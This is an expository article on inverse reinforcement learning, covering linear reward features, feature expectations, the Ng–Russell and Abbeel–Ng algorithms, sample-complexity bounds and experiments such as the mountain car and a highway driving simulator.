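# Feature selection in inverse reinforcement learning and the history of hand-crafted reward features

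## What is a reward feature, and what is inverse reinforcement learning?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of working out what someone is trying to achieve from a record of what they do. The answer is a reward function, which gives each situation a number, with higher numbers for better situations. Arora and Doshi (2021), in *A survey of inverse reinforcement learning*, list helicopter flight among the early applications. In that case, an algorithm inferred an expert pilot's preferences over 24 properties of the flight. Researchers call such properties features. In most IRL work on large problems, a person writes down the features, and the algorithm learns only how much each one counts. Choi and Kim (2013), in *Bayesian Nonparametric Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, observe that the result then depends heavily on which features the person chose.

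### Markov decision processes

IRL usually starts from a Markov decision process (MDP), the standard mathematical model of a series of choices. An MDP has five parts, which can be illustrated with a car on a highway. A state s describes the situation at one moment: the car's lane and speed, and where the other cars are. An action a is something the driver can do, such as braking or moving one lane to the right. The transition probabilities give the chance of each possible next state after a given action in a given state, since nobody can predict exactly what the other drivers will do. The reward R(s) is a number for each state. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards by multiplying a reward t steps away by γᵗ. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35 per cent of its original value. The word "Markov" refers to the assumption that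 the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action.

A policy π is a rule that says which action to take, or with what probability, in each state. Its value is the discounted total of reward that it collects on average:

V(π) = E[ R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + … | π ]

Here s₀, s₁, s₂ are the states the car passes through, and E is the average over all random outcomes. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher value. Reinforcement learning is the search for an optimal policy when the reward is known.

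Often nobody knows how to write the reward. Arora and Doshi give the example of a car merging onto a busy freeway. A designer might grant +1 for any action that brings the car's speed closer to that of the car it must follow, and −1 for any action that moves it further away. This reward covers speed but ignores the gaps in front and behind, so the designer has to revise it. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004), Abbeel and Ng admit that they drive competently but could not confidently specify a reward for driving well. A driver trades off following distance, speed, pedestrians, the curb and the nuisance of changing lanes, and would struggle to put a number on any of these, but could much more easily show someone how to drive.

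### From behaviour back to reward

In IRL, the learner instead receives the MDP without its reward, together with demonstrations, which are recorded sequences of states and actions from an expert (whoever the learner is learning from). It then looks for a reward under which the expert's behaviour is optimal, or close to it. According to an introduction on the forum LessWrong, Stuart Russell posed the problem in 1998, partly because nobody can directly observe the reward functions of people and animals. *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) gave the first algorithms for it.

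*Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a robot that has to cross a city quickly to show why it can be better to learn an expert's preferences than to copy the expert's actions. A robot that has only learned from example routes to turn right at a certain intersection will not know what to do at an intersection the expert never visited. But if it learns that the expert prefers roads with higher speed limits and fewer stop signs, it can plan a route through streets that appear in no demonstration. It can only learn this if its description of a road includes speed limits and stop signs.

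IRL is ill-posed, which means that the data do not determine a single answer. If the reward is zero in every state, every policy has a value of zero, so every policy is optimal, including the expert's. As Jordan Alexander points out in The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018), this reward is always a possible solution to the IRL problem, but a useless one. Multiplying a reward by a positive constant also leaves the optimal policies unchanged, so we can't infer the reward's scale from behaviour. Ng and Russell use the term degeneracy to describe how a large set of rewards can make the same policy optimal.

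More demonstrations help only up to a point. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) treats an expert who acts partly at random, choosing each action with a probability that grows exponentially with its long-run value. Even a learner that knows these probabilities exactly can't identify the reward, because they depend only on the differences between the actions' long-run values. Any change to the reward that raises the long-run value of every action in a state by the same amount leaves the behaviour unchanged. One reward that always fits is the logarithm of the expert's own action probabilities, which just restates the behaviour. Many others fit too. A lemma in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that for any function giving the long-run value of each state, provided it is zero at the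 final step, exactly one reward yields both that value function and the observed policy.

An IRL algorithm therefore needs another criterion for choosing among rewards. Ng and Russell looked for the reward under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by the widest margin. Maximum entropy IRL, a later method, assumes that a trajectory's probability grows exponentially with its reward and fits the reward by maximum likelihood. Researchers also narrow the search by considering only rewards of a certain form, usually a weighted sum of features.

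### Features, weights and the linear reward

A feature φᵢ is a function that turns a state into a number. It might be the distance to the nearest car, or it might be 1 when the car is in the right lane and 0 otherwise. A weight wᵢ is the number by which the reward multiplies that feature. With k features the reward is

R(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + … + wₖφₖ(s) = w·φ(s)

where the dot is shorthand for multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. A positive weight makes the feature desirable and a negative weight makes it something to avoid. A feature may also depend on the action taken, and the algebra stays the same.

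Abbeel and Ng's driving simulator illustrates the different roles of features and weights. They described each moment on a simulated highway with 15 features, which covered the car's lane and its distance from the closest car in that lane. One of them then drove for two minutes in each of several styles. The algorithm gave collisions a weight of −0.0767 for a careful style and +0.2340 for a style that aimed to hit as many cars as possible. The features were identical in both cases, so only the weights differed. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (Shah, Lisowska and colleagues, 2026) applies the same division to a mixed population, in which everyone shares one set of features but each type of person has their own weights. For instance, some drivers want the shortest route, and others will go further for pleasant scenery.

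This kind of reward is called linear because it is linear in the weights, so doubling the weight on a feature doubles that feature's contribution to the reward. The reward need not be linear in the state, because the features can be any function of the state. Let d be the distance to the car ahead. A designer who thinks that danger climbs steeply as the gap closes can use 1/d as a feature, and one who cares only about a minimum gap can use a feature that is 1 when d is under ten metres and 0 otherwise. Either feature gives a linear reward, even though its plot against distance is not a straight line.

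The choice of features determines which rewards a linear reward function can express. In *Automated Feature Selection for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Baimukashev, Alcan and Kyrki (2024) use the standard example of a pendulum that a motor must swing upright and hold there. The reward penalises the squares of the angle, the angular velocity and the torque. It is quadratic in the angle but linear in its three features, which are the squared terms. If the designer had used the raw angle instead of its square, no weight would have worked, because a straight line through zero rewards leaning one way and penalises leaning the other. Abbeel and Ng note that a linear function with a separate feature for every combination of state and action can represent any reward.

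### Feature expectations

The linear form has a consequence on which much of the later work rests. Define the feature expectations of a policy, written μ(π), as the discounted total of each feature that the policy accumulates on average:

μ(π) = E[ φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + … | π ]

This is a list of k numbers, one for each feature. For a driving policy it might hold the expected number of collisions and the expected time in the right lane, both discounted. Abbeel and Ng then derive the value of a policy in three lines, writing Σ for the sum over all time steps t:

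V(π) = E[ Σ γᵗ R(sₜ) | π ]

= E[ Σ γᵗ w·φ(sₜ) | π ]

= w·E[ Σ γᵗ φ(sₜ) | π ] = w·μ(π)

The first line defines value. The second writes the reward as a weighted sum of features. The third moves w outside the sum and the average, which is valid because the weights are the same at every step and in every run.

So the value of a policy depends on the policy only through its feature expectations, μ(π). Two drivers with the same feature expectations earn the same value under every possible set of weights, even if their trips look different. The learner can estimate the expert's feature expectations without knowing any weights, by adding up the discounted features along each recorded trajectory and averaging over the recordings.

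The identity also lets us write IRL as a set of linear inequalities on the weights. If the expert's policy πᴱ is optimal, then w·μ(πᴱ) ≥ w·μ(π) for every other policy π. Gammelli and colleagues note that w = 0, which makes the reward zero everywhere, satisfies all of these inequalities.

### A worked example with three drives

Suppose a driver can choose among three drives, and the reward has two features, the number of collisions (with weight w₁) and the minutes spent in the right lane (with weight w₂). To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume that rewards are not discounted and that each drive has a certain outcome.

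| Drive | Collisions | Minutes in right lane | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 5 | 5w₂ |
| B | 0 | 3 | 3w₂ |
| C | 1 | 9 | w₁ + 9w₂ |

The driver picks A. A is at least as good as B when 5w₂ ≥ 3w₂, which simplifies to w₂ ≥ 0. A is at least as good as C when 5w₂ ≥ w₁ + 9w₂, which simplifies to w₁ ≤ −4w₂. The choice is consistent with exactly those pairs of weights that meet both conditions.

On a plot of w₁ against w₂, the remaining pairs form a wedge about 14 degrees wide, down from the original 360. The driver does not dislike the right lane, and if the lane matters at all, a collision is at least as bad as spending four fewer minutes there.

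The driver's choice of A does not determine how much worse a collision is than losing four minutes in the right lane. The weights (−5, 1) give the three drives values of 5, 3 and 4, while (−500, 1) gives 5, 3 and −491, so A wins under both. The pair (−1, 0) also fits, with A and B tied, as does (0, 0), with all three tied. Now suppose there is a fourth drive, with one collision and 30 minutes in the right lane. It is worth 25 under (−5, 1), far more than A, but −470 under (−500, 1), far less than A. A learner that settled on (−5, 1) would therefore accept a collision in exchange for half an hour in the right lane, and nothing in the driver's original choice contradicts this. If the driver had seen the fourth drive and still picked A, the second condition would have tightened to w₁ ≤ −25w₂. That would rule out (−5, 1) but still not determine the weights.

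All of this assumes that the driver cares only about collisions and lane time. If the driver chose A for its view of the sea, adjusting w₁ and w₂ will not reveal that.

### Selecting, constructing and learning features

Obtaining the features is a separate problem, which researchers have approached in several ways. Choi and Kim's simulated highway helps show how these approaches differ. The road has three lanes, and the car can travel at speeds from 1 to 4 among police and civilian cars and motorcycles. The expert drives as fast as possible but avoids speeds 3 and 4 within a distance of 2 from a police vehicle. The learner starts with 31 yes-or-no features: four for the speed, three for the lane, and 24 for the distance to the nearest vehicle of each kind.

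Feature selection means choosing a subset of a given list of features. On this highway, a good selection would keep the features for speed and distance to police vehicles, and discard those for lanes and civilian traffic. The discarded ones are distractor features, which have no part in the true reward. Baimukashev and colleagues prefer a short list because it makes the reward simpler and the learner less likely to be misled by noise and accidental correlations.

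Selection alone cannot recover this expert's reward, however. Suppose the reward adds one amount for going fast and another for being near the police. Going fast then changes the reward by the same amount whether or not the police are near, but the expert wants the change to be positive on an open road and negative near a patrol car, which no pair of weights can achieve. Feature construction solves this problem by combining given features into new ones. A feature that is 1 when the speed is 3 or more *and* a police vehicle is within a distance of 2 can have its own large negative weight, so the reward can again be written as a weighted sum. Choi and Kim call the given features atomic and the combinations composite, and their algorithm forms composites with "and" and "not".

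An algorithm can construct features without selecting them. *Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Popović and Koltun, 2010) tested one such method, MMPBoost, on a simulated highway. MMPBoost kept adding features but had no way to tell relevant ones from irrelevant ones, and the irrelevant ones made it perform poorly. The car it trained drove a short distance and then slowed to the lowest speed, which the expert had not done.

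In feature learning, the learner fits a feature directly to raw states instead of using a list of features. It usually does this with a neural network, a flexible function with many adjustable numbers. For a car, the network might take in the positions and speeds of surrounding vehicles and output a single number that comes to reflect how hemmed in the car is, although no engineer defined that feature.

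## Why were rewards in large state spaces written as weighted sums of features?

Engineers were inferring objectives from behaviour decades before anyone used the term inverse reinforcement learning. In control theory, the mathematics of steering machines, engineers usually minimise a cost instead of maximising a reward. The inverse problem is to find a cost that a given controller minimises. Kalman (1964), in *When Is a Linear System Optimal?*, set out to formulate this problem and solve it in certain cases.

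Kalman worked with quadratic costs. For a cart that a motor must hold at a mark on a track, the cost at each moment might be q₁x² + q₂v² + ru², where x is the cart's distance from the mark, v is its speed and u is the motor's force. Like the pendulum reward, this is a weighted sum of squared terms. Engineers liked such costs because, when the machine obeys linear equations, the best controller is also linear, meaning that the force is a fixed multiple of x plus a fixed multiple of v. Squares and products of this kind reappear much later as candidate features for continuous states.

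Kreindler and Jameson (1972) showed that if a quadratic cost can include products of state and control, such as xu, then every linear system whose controller reacts only to the current state is optimal for some quadratic cost. This is true even when the controller is badly tuned, so finding such a cost doesn't show whether the controller serves a sensible goal.

Movement scientists went to the other extreme and used costs with a single term. In 1984 Hogan proposed that the nervous system plans reaching movements to minimise jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. The cost is the squared jerk added up over the movement. *Invariant properties of upper limb movement trajectory control* gives the path that minimises it, from x₀ to x_f in a time d:

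x(t) = x₀ + (x_f − x₀)(10τ³ − 15τ⁴ + 6τ⁵), with τ = t/d

In the minimum-jerk model, the hand's speed rises and falls in a bell shape and peaks halfway through the reach, at 1.875 times the average. A 40-centimetre reach that takes one second should therefore peak at 75 centimetres per second. In 1989 Uno, Kawato and Suzuki proposed a different cost, the squared rate of change of the torques at the joints. Jerk depends only on how the hand moves, whereas torque also depends on the arm's mass and on anything the hand is carrying, so the two costs can predict different movements. Neither model had weights to fit, so comparing its predicted movements with recordings tested only the choice of feature.

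### One reward for every state

Ng and Russell began with an algorithm for a finite number of states. It gives each state its own reward, which allows far more freedom than a weighted sum of features, and it assumes the learner knows the transition probabilities and the expert's whole policy.

Suppose there are N states, and let R be the list of their rewards. Number the actions in each state so that the expert's choice is always a₁. For each action a, let P_a be the N-by-N table of transition probabilities, with one row for each current state. Oh, in the lecture *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derives the condition for the expert to be optimal in a few steps. The value of a state under the expert's policy is its own reward plus the discounted value of whatever comes next:

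V = R + γP_{a₁}V, which gives V = (I − γP_{a₁})⁻¹R

Here I is the identity matrix, and the exponent −1 denotes a matrix inverse. The current state's reward is the same whichever action the expert takes, so only the next state matters for the choice. The expert's action is best when P_{a₁}V ≥ P_aV for every other action a. Substituting for V gives

(P_{a₁} − P_a)(I − γP_{a₁})⁻¹R ≥ 0

The learner can compute everything to the left of R, so each row is a linear inequality on the rewards. A grid of 25 squares with four possible moves gives 75 inequalities, one for each move the expert rejected in each square.

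A reward makes the expert's policy optimal if and only if it meets this condition. But Juneja (2020) points out that any constant reward, including zero, meets it. Requiring the expert's policy to be the *only* optimal one excludes the zero reward but still allows rewards arbitrarily close to it, as Vaidyanath explains in the review *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

Ng and Russell therefore added two preferences. Adams, Cody and Beling (2022), in a second survey called *A survey of inverse reinforcement learning*, write the resulting problem as follows:

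maximise Σₛ (gap in state s) − λ Σₛ |R(s)|

subject to the inequalities above and to |R(s)| ≤ Rmax in every state

The gap in a state is the expected value of the next state after the expert's action, minus the same quantity after the best alternative action. A large gap means that the expert's action is clearly better under that reward. Doubling every reward doubles every gap, so without the limit Rmax the gaps could grow indefinitely. The second term subtracts λ times the sum of the rewards' absolute values. According to *A survey of inverse reinforcement learning techniques* (Shao and Er, 2012), the aim was a simple reward, with large values in a few states and small ones in most.

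This is a linear program, which maximises a weighted sum of unknowns subject to linear inequalities, and standard software solves it efficiently. The gap involves picking out the best alternative, which is not a linear operation. This is usually handled by giving each state an extra unknown that may not exceed the expert's advantage over each alternative. Maximising the sum of these unknowns raises each one until it equals the smallest advantage. A similar trick handles the absolute values.

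A corridor of three rooms shows what the λ term does. The expert always moves right, and on reaching room 3 keeps pushing against the end wall and stays there. The only alternative is to move left, which in room 1 also means staying put. With γ = 0.9, the three gaps add up to 3.8R₃ − 1.8R₂ − 2R₁. If Rmax is 1, the program returns these rewards:

| λ | Room 1 | Room 2 | Room 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 1.8 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
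| between 1.8 and 2 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| between 2 and 3.8 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| above 3.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

As λ rises, the rewards for the rooms drop to zero one after another, until all of them are zero at λ = 3.8. Vaidyanath reports that Ng and Russell found that such a threshold exists in general, and concludes that the best λ lies just below it. In the corridor, a λ just below 3.8 gives a reward for room 3 alone, which is how most people would describe the expert's goal. But the expert's behaviour is optimal under every reward in the table, so the choice among them depends on λ.

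### When the states are infinite

A table can't list the reward for every state when states include a continuous quantity such as a car's position, because it would need infinitely many entries. The unknown is then a function, and Juneja notes that solving for it in full generality would take variational calculus, the branch of mathematics that optimises over functions. Even in a very long finite table, each entry would be a separate unknown, so an estimate of the reward at one position would give no information about the reward a centimetre away.

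Ng and Russell required the reward to be a weighted sum of d fixed features, which they called basis functions, with weights α₁ to α_d.

Let Vᵢ(s) be the value that the expert's policy would have from state s if φᵢ were the entire reward. The policy's value under the full reward is then a weighted sum with the same weights:

V(s) = α₁V₁(s) + α₂V₂(s) + … + α_dV_d(s)

The learner can compute each Vᵢ before finding any of the weights. In every state, the expert's action must lead to a next state with at least as high an expected value as any alternative action would. With each Vᵢ already computed, this requirement is a linear inequality in α₁ to α_d for each state and alternative action. The problem is still a linear program, but with d unknowns instead of infinitely many.

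This only works if the weights are the only unknowns. If the designer also wanted the algorithm to find the best location c for a bump-shaped feature such as exp(−(x − c)²), the inequalities would no longer be linear, because the value is not linear in c, and linear programming would not apply. A person therefore had to fix everything inside a feature, including its location, its width and the variables it depends on, before the fitting began.

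Two difficulties remain. There is still one set of inequalities for every state, and hence infinitely many, so the algorithm checks only a finite sample of states. The expert could turn out to be suboptimal at states outside the sample. The other difficulty is that the true reward may not be a weighted sum of the chosen features at all. In that case, as Shao and Er observe, it may be that only the zero reward satisfies every inequality. Ng and Russell therefore allowed violations at a price. Adams and colleagues give the function they used, which leaves a positive advantage x as it is and counts a negative one double:

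p(x) = x if x ≥ 0, and p(x) = 2x if x < 0

The program chooses weights between −1 and 1 to maximise the sum over sampled states of the smallest p(x) among the alternatives, where x is the expert's advantage over an alternative and p doubles x if it is negative. Suppose one set of weights gives the expert an advantage of 3 in one state and a disadvantage of 1 in another. It scores 3 − 2 = 1, which is higher than the 0.8 scored by weights that give an advantage of 0.4 in both. The program can therefore select a reward under which the expert makes a mistake over one under which the expert makes none. A designer who sees the expert do worse than an alternative in some states can't tell from this alone whether the expert erred or the feature list was inadequate.

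The third algorithm needs only recorded trajectories and a simulator, instead of the expert's full policy. It first estimates the feature expectations of the expert and of an arbitrary policy. A linear program then finds the weights that most favour the expert over that policy. Reinforcement learning finds the best policy for those weights, and the linear program runs again with this policy added to the comparison. In *Learning From Observing Behavior*, Parr (2024) calls this procedure an important first step but not very practical or efficient. Abbeel and Ng later provided a guarantee for a similar procedure.

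### The mountain car

Ng and Russell tested the method for infinite state spaces on the mountain car, a standard test problem. A car sits in a valley with an engine too weak to climb the right-hand slope directly, so it must first back up the left-hand slope to gather speed. The state is the car's position and velocity, but the reward depends on position alone. They wrote the reward as a weighted sum of 26 Gaussian basis functions, which are bell-shaped bumps spaced evenly along the track. Each feature is close to 1 when the car is near the centre of its bump and close to 0 when the car is far away.

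In the first version, the true reward was −1 for every step until the car reached the top, and the recovered reward matched it closely. In a harder version, the true reward was 1 in a band around the valley floor and 0 everywhere else. The algorithm recovered a hump over the right stretch of track, but also a false one at the right-hand end, where a fast car cannot avoid running off the track. The best policy for the recovered reward was nearly as good as the best policy for the true one.

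The 26 bumps favour no part of the track, so the algorithm had to find where the reward lay. But the designers had already decided that velocity does not matter, and no choice of 26 weights can reward arriving slowly at the top or saving fuel. They had also limited how sharply the reward can change, because a sum of wide bumps can't reproduce a narrow spike. These decisions did little harm because the true rewards in both versions depended on position and were flat over long stretches. The experiment is good evidence that the algorithm can find weights when the features suit the task, but it doesn't test what happens when they don't.

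The algorithm also did not choose among the features. The λ penalty in the finite-state program acts on the rewards of states. If each state is treated as a feature that is 1 there and 0 elsewhere, the penalty does discard features, as it did with two of the rooms in the corridor. But it cannot discard lane as irrelevant while keeping speed. The program for infinite spaces penalises violated inequalities and caps the size of each weight, but neither the penalty nor the cap pushes the weight of an irrelevant feature to zero.

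### How a grid of features grows

If bumps along a track work for position, the obvious remedy for the missing velocity is to cover that as well. Each of the 26 positions then needs 26 bumps for the different velocities. The number of features is 26 raised to the number of state variables:

| State variables | Features in the grid |
|---|---|
| 1 | 26 |
| 2 | 676 |
| 3 | 17,576 |
| 4 | 456,976 |
| 6 | 308,915,776 |

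Six variables describe the position and velocity of a single point moving in three dimensions. A helicopter also has an orientation and a rate of rotation, which brings the total to 12 variables and the grid to about 95 quadrillion features. Computing time is one problem with a grid this large. Another is that a demonstration passes through only a tiny fraction of it, so the recordings would provide almost no information about most of the weights.

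Grids remain in use for small problems. *Non-Convex Sparse Reinforcement Learning via Non-Monotone Inclusions* (2026) covers the two variables of the mountain car problem with five grids, from 2 by 2 up to 32 by 32, for a total of 1,364 bump-shaped features. Adding a constant and 500 other features, then repeating the whole set for each of three actions, gives 5,595 features, whose weights are fitted from at most 500 samples. The paper concerns ordinary reinforcement learning, where the reward is known, but it shows that even in two dimensions a grid can easily produce more features than there are samples.

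A person who understands the task can choose much better features than a grid provides. The distance to the car ahead, for example, reduces two positions to one number, and a weight learned for it on one stretch of road applies on every other. This is how the helicopter researchers could describe flight with 24 features. The saving depends entirely on the designer's judgement about what matters, which the linear program cannot correct.

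Qiao and Beling (2012), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Process*, object that a linear reward may be unreasonable for many practical problems. Their method replaces the weighted sum with the assumption that similar states have similar rewards. To measure similarity, however, it first converts each state into a list of features, which someone still has to choose.

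## What does matching an expert's feature totals guarantee?

Ng and Russell tried to find the expert's reward. Four years later, Abbeel and Ng sought only a policy that earns about as much as the expert does under the expert's own reward, whatever that reward is. A policy's value is w·μ(π), so a learner can achieve this without knowing w by matching the expert's feature expectations. Gammelli and colleagues still teach the subject this way.

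### The central bound

Abbeel and Ng assume that every feature lies between 0 and 1 and that the absolute values of the true weights add up to at most 1. Write μᴱ for the expert's feature expectations, and suppose the learner has found a policy π̃ whose feature expectations are within a distance ε of them. Distance here is the ordinary straight-line kind: square the gap in each feature, add up the squares and take the root. Writing ‖·‖ for the length of a list of numbers in this sense, we get

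|V(π̃) − V(πᴱ)| = |w·(μ(π̃) − μᴱ)| ≤ ‖w‖ ‖μ(π̃) − μᴱ‖ ≤ 1 × ε = ε

The equality uses V = w·μ. The next step uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, under which a dot product can't exceed the product of the two vectors' lengths. The last step holds because the length of w is at most the sum of the absolute values of its entries.

The proof doesn't assume a particular w, so the bound holds for every allowed set of weights, including the true one. A policy that matches the expert does about as well as the expert under all allowed weights, so matching can't identify the true ones.

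### Finding a policy that matches

The algorithm builds up a list of policies:

1. Estimate μᴱ from the demonstrations. Pick any policy to start the list, and estimate its feature expectations too.
2. Find the weights, of length at most 1, under which the expert beats every policy on the list by the widest margin t.
3. If t is at most ε, stop.
4. Use reinforcement learning to find the best policy for these weights, add it to the list and go back to step 2.

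This is close to Ng and Russell's algorithm for recorded trajectories, but the limit on the length of w turns step 2 from a linear program into a quadratic one.

A small example shows what the weights do. Suppose there are two features, the share of time a car spends in the right lane and the share it spends tailgating. The expert's totals are 0.6 and 0.1. The car can follow three policies, or a mix of them:

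| Policy | Right lane | Tailgating |
|---|---|---|
| Keep left | 0 | 0 |
| Always right | 1 | 0.5 |
| Right when clear | 0.5 | 0 |

The list starts with "keep left". The expert's totals exceed that policy's by 0.6 for time in the right lane and 0.1 for tailgating, so the weights are proportional to (6, 1), and the best policy for them is "always right". The mix of these two policies that comes closest to the expert has totals of 0.52 and 0.26. Its right-lane total is 0.08 too low and its tailgating total is 0.16 too high, so the next weights are proportional to (1, −2). The best policy for these is "right when clear". A mix of 20 per cent "always right" and 80 per cent "right when clear" matches the expert's totals of 0.6 and 0.1 exactly, so the algorithm stops.

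The algorithm has matched the expert's feature totals exactly, yet the expert's behaviour is not optimal under either set of weights it used. The only nonzero weights that make this expert optimal are proportional to (1, −1), and the algorithm never used them. Each w is the direction in which the expert's feature totals still differ from those of the best mix so far.

To follow a mix, the car picks one policy at random at the start of each drive and keeps to it. In the example, the car tailgates for half of one drive in five and not at all on the others, while the expert may have tailgated briefly on every drive. The totals agree on average, but individual drives can look quite different. A designer who dislikes mixes can instead inspect the policies on the list, since for any allowed weights at least one of them comes within ε of the expert.

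Abbeel and Ng proved that the number of rounds grows no faster than k/((1−γ)ε)² times a logarithm, where k is the number of features. They also gave a simpler version, the projection method, which avoids the quadratic program by tracking a single mix and moving it towards each new policy. Zahavy, Cohen and colleagues showed in *Apprenticeship Learning via Frank-Wolfe* (2019) that the projection method is equivalent to the Frank–Wolfe algorithm, a standard convex optimisation method. A known variant of that algorithm converges much faster, shrinking the error by a constant factor each round.

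### How many demonstrations does it take?

The learner only has an estimate of μᴱ, which is inaccurate if there are few demonstrations. Abbeel and Ng allow half of ε for this inaccuracy and leave the other half for the algorithm. To keep the overall distance below ε/2, it is enough to estimate each of the k features to within ε/(2√k). A discounted total of a feature between 0 and 1 lies between 0 and 1/(1−γ), and Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average of m such totals is likely to stray from its true value. Adding up the chances of a large error over all k features, and requiring the sum to be at most δ, gives

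m ≥ 2k/(ε(1−γ))² × log(2k/δ)

With γ = 0.9, no policy can collect a total reward of more than 10, so ε = 1 is a tolerance of a tenth of the maximum. For a 95 per cent chance of success (δ = 0.05), the formula requires about 12,000 trajectories for 10 features and about 100,000 for 64.

Syed and Schapire removed the factor k in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* (2007). The absolute values of the weights add up to at most 1, so an error in the value can't exceed the largest error in any single feature, and each feature doesn't have to be estimated √k times more accurately. They proved this for their own algorithm but believed it also holds for the projection method. Their formula requires about 11,000 trajectories for 10 features and 14,000 for 64.

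In practice Abbeel and Ng needed far fewer trajectories than the formula requires. Their first experiment used a grid of 128 by 128 squares, divided into 64 square regions with one feature each, equal to 1 inside the region and 0 elsewhere. Each region had a 90 per cent chance of having no reward, and the rest received random positive weights. The expert could move in four directions, but 30 per cent of moves failed and sent it in a random direction. The discount factor was 0.99, which raises the maximum total to 100. Since the formula depends on ε and γ only through ε(1−γ), a tolerance of a tenth of the maximum again requires about 100,000 trajectories, but a handful was enough to approach the expert's performance. Copying the expert's action in each square, and acting at random in squares missing from the demonstrations, needed far more trajectories.

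They also ran the algorithm with only the features that had non-zero weights, typically about six of the 64, and it learned from even fewer trajectories. This is early evidence that irrelevant features increase the number of demonstrations needed, although the experimenters knew which features to remove because they had written the reward themselves.

The gap between 100,000 and a handful has several causes. The formula must hold for every allowed reward, whereas the experiment scored the learner on one. The experiment also reported the score of the best policy on the returned list, and a user who doesn't know the true reward could not pick out that policy as reliably. Finally, Hoeffding's inequality allows for feature totals that swing across their whole range from one demonstration to the next, but most experts are more consistent. If a total has a standard deviation of 0.5, the average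 of 25 demonstrations is typically off by about 0.1, even if the total could be anywhere between 0 and 10. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) gives a version of the guarantee whose main term depends on the variance of the expert's feature totals, so it requires fewer demonstrations from a consistent expert.

Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, measured how loose the older bounds are. They generated 200 random 9-by-9 grids with eight features and γ = 0.9, and calculated the loss that Syed and Schapire's bound allows after a given number of demonstrations. After one demonstration it allowed a loss of 142.59, although no policy in these grids can lose more than 10. Brown and Niekum's method draws many sets of weights that would plausibly explain the expert's actions, computes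 the learner's loss under each and takes a high percentile as the bound. After one demonstration it gave a bound of 0.94, and the true loss was within this bound in 98 per cent of the grids. The older bound would have needed 23,146 demonstrations to get that low. But Brown and Niekum's bound, unlike the older one, depends on a model of how the expert makes mistakes.

### Five driving styles

The driving simulator put the algorithm to a harder test, because nobody had written down a true reward. The car travelled at 25 metres per second, faster than all the other traffic, and could steer into any of three lanes or drive off the road on either side. The algorithm had a single demonstration of each style, where the formula would require about 19,000 for the simulator's 15 features at the tolerance used above. After 30 rounds Abbeel and Ng picked a policy from the list by watching it drive. The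 five styles were:

- nice: avoid collisions above all, and prefer lanes further to the right
- nasty: hit as many cars as possible
- right lane nice: stay in the right lane, but leave the road to avoid a car
- right lane nasty: drive off the road on the right, but return to hit cars
- middle lane: stay in the middle lane and ignore all other cars

They published these weights for six of the features, here rounded to three decimals:

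| Style | Collision | Off-road left | Left lane | Middle lane | Right lane | Off-road right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nice | −0.077 | −0.044 | 0.008 | 0.008 | 0.032 | −0.004 |
| Nasty | 0.234 | −0.110 | 0.009 | 0.049 | 0.058 | −0.006 |
| Right lane nice | −0.106 | −0.005 | −0.057 | −0.039 | 0.093 | 0.008 |
| Right lane nasty | 0.108 | 0.000 | −0.049 | −0.067 | 0.059 | 0.056 |
| Middle lane | 0.009 | −0.011 | −0.277 | 0.813 | −0.510 | −0.015 |

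Abbeel and Ng judged that the learned policies reproduced every driving style, but the feature totals agree closely in some cases and loosely in others. The nice driver and the learner both spent 60 per cent of the time in the right lane. The nasty driver spent 47 per cent of the time in the middle lane and 47 per cent in the right, whereas the learner spent 32 per cent in the middle lane and 58 per cent in the right.

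Abbeel and Ng note that the weights generally make intuitive sense, but stress that their theory guarantees nothing about them. A negative weight on a lane doesn't show that the driver disliked it. In the last row, the middle-lane driver never entered the left or the right lane and so showed no preference between them, yet the right lane's weight is almost twice as negative. In the projection method, each weight is the expert's total minus that of the current mix. If these weights came from that method, they mean only that the mix was spending 51 per cent of its time in the right lane and 28 per cent in the left. The five weights for the car's lateral position also add up to zero in every row, apart from rounding, because the car is always in exactly one of the five positions. The expert's totals and the mix's therefore add up to the same amount, and their differences cancel.

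### When matching is not enough

The bound assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of the chosen features. Suppose instead that it is w·φ(s) + e(s), where e(s) is a part that the features can't express and is never larger than η in absolute value. Over a whole trajectory, the discounted total of e lies between −η/(1−γ) and η/(1−γ). In the worst case the expert always gets the upper end of this range and the learner always gets the lower end, so

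V(πᴱ) − V(π̃) ≤ ε + 2η/(1−γ)

Syed and Schapire state the extra term explicitly, and Abbeel and Ng describe it as a graceful degradation, which is true if η is small. With γ = 0.9, a missing part worth up to 0.05 per step can add 1 to the loss, as much as the whole tolerance in the earlier calculation. With γ = 0.99, it can add 10. More demonstrations don't reduce this term.

The guarantee also depends on the units of the features. *Apprenticeship Learning using Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Gradient Methods* (2012) argues that Abbeel and Ng's guarantee holds only if the features are scaled to match their true scaling. The earlier driver's choice among three drives was consistent with weights of (−5, 1) and of (−500, 1) on collisions and minutes in the right lane. If the learner matches the feature totals to within 0.1, the bound on its loss is about 0.5 for the first pair of weights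 and 50 for the second. Abbeel and Ng's limit on the size of the weights rules out such numbers, but only by changing the units of the loss. The learner still treats a gap of 0.1 in collisions as no worse than a gap of 0.1 in lane time.

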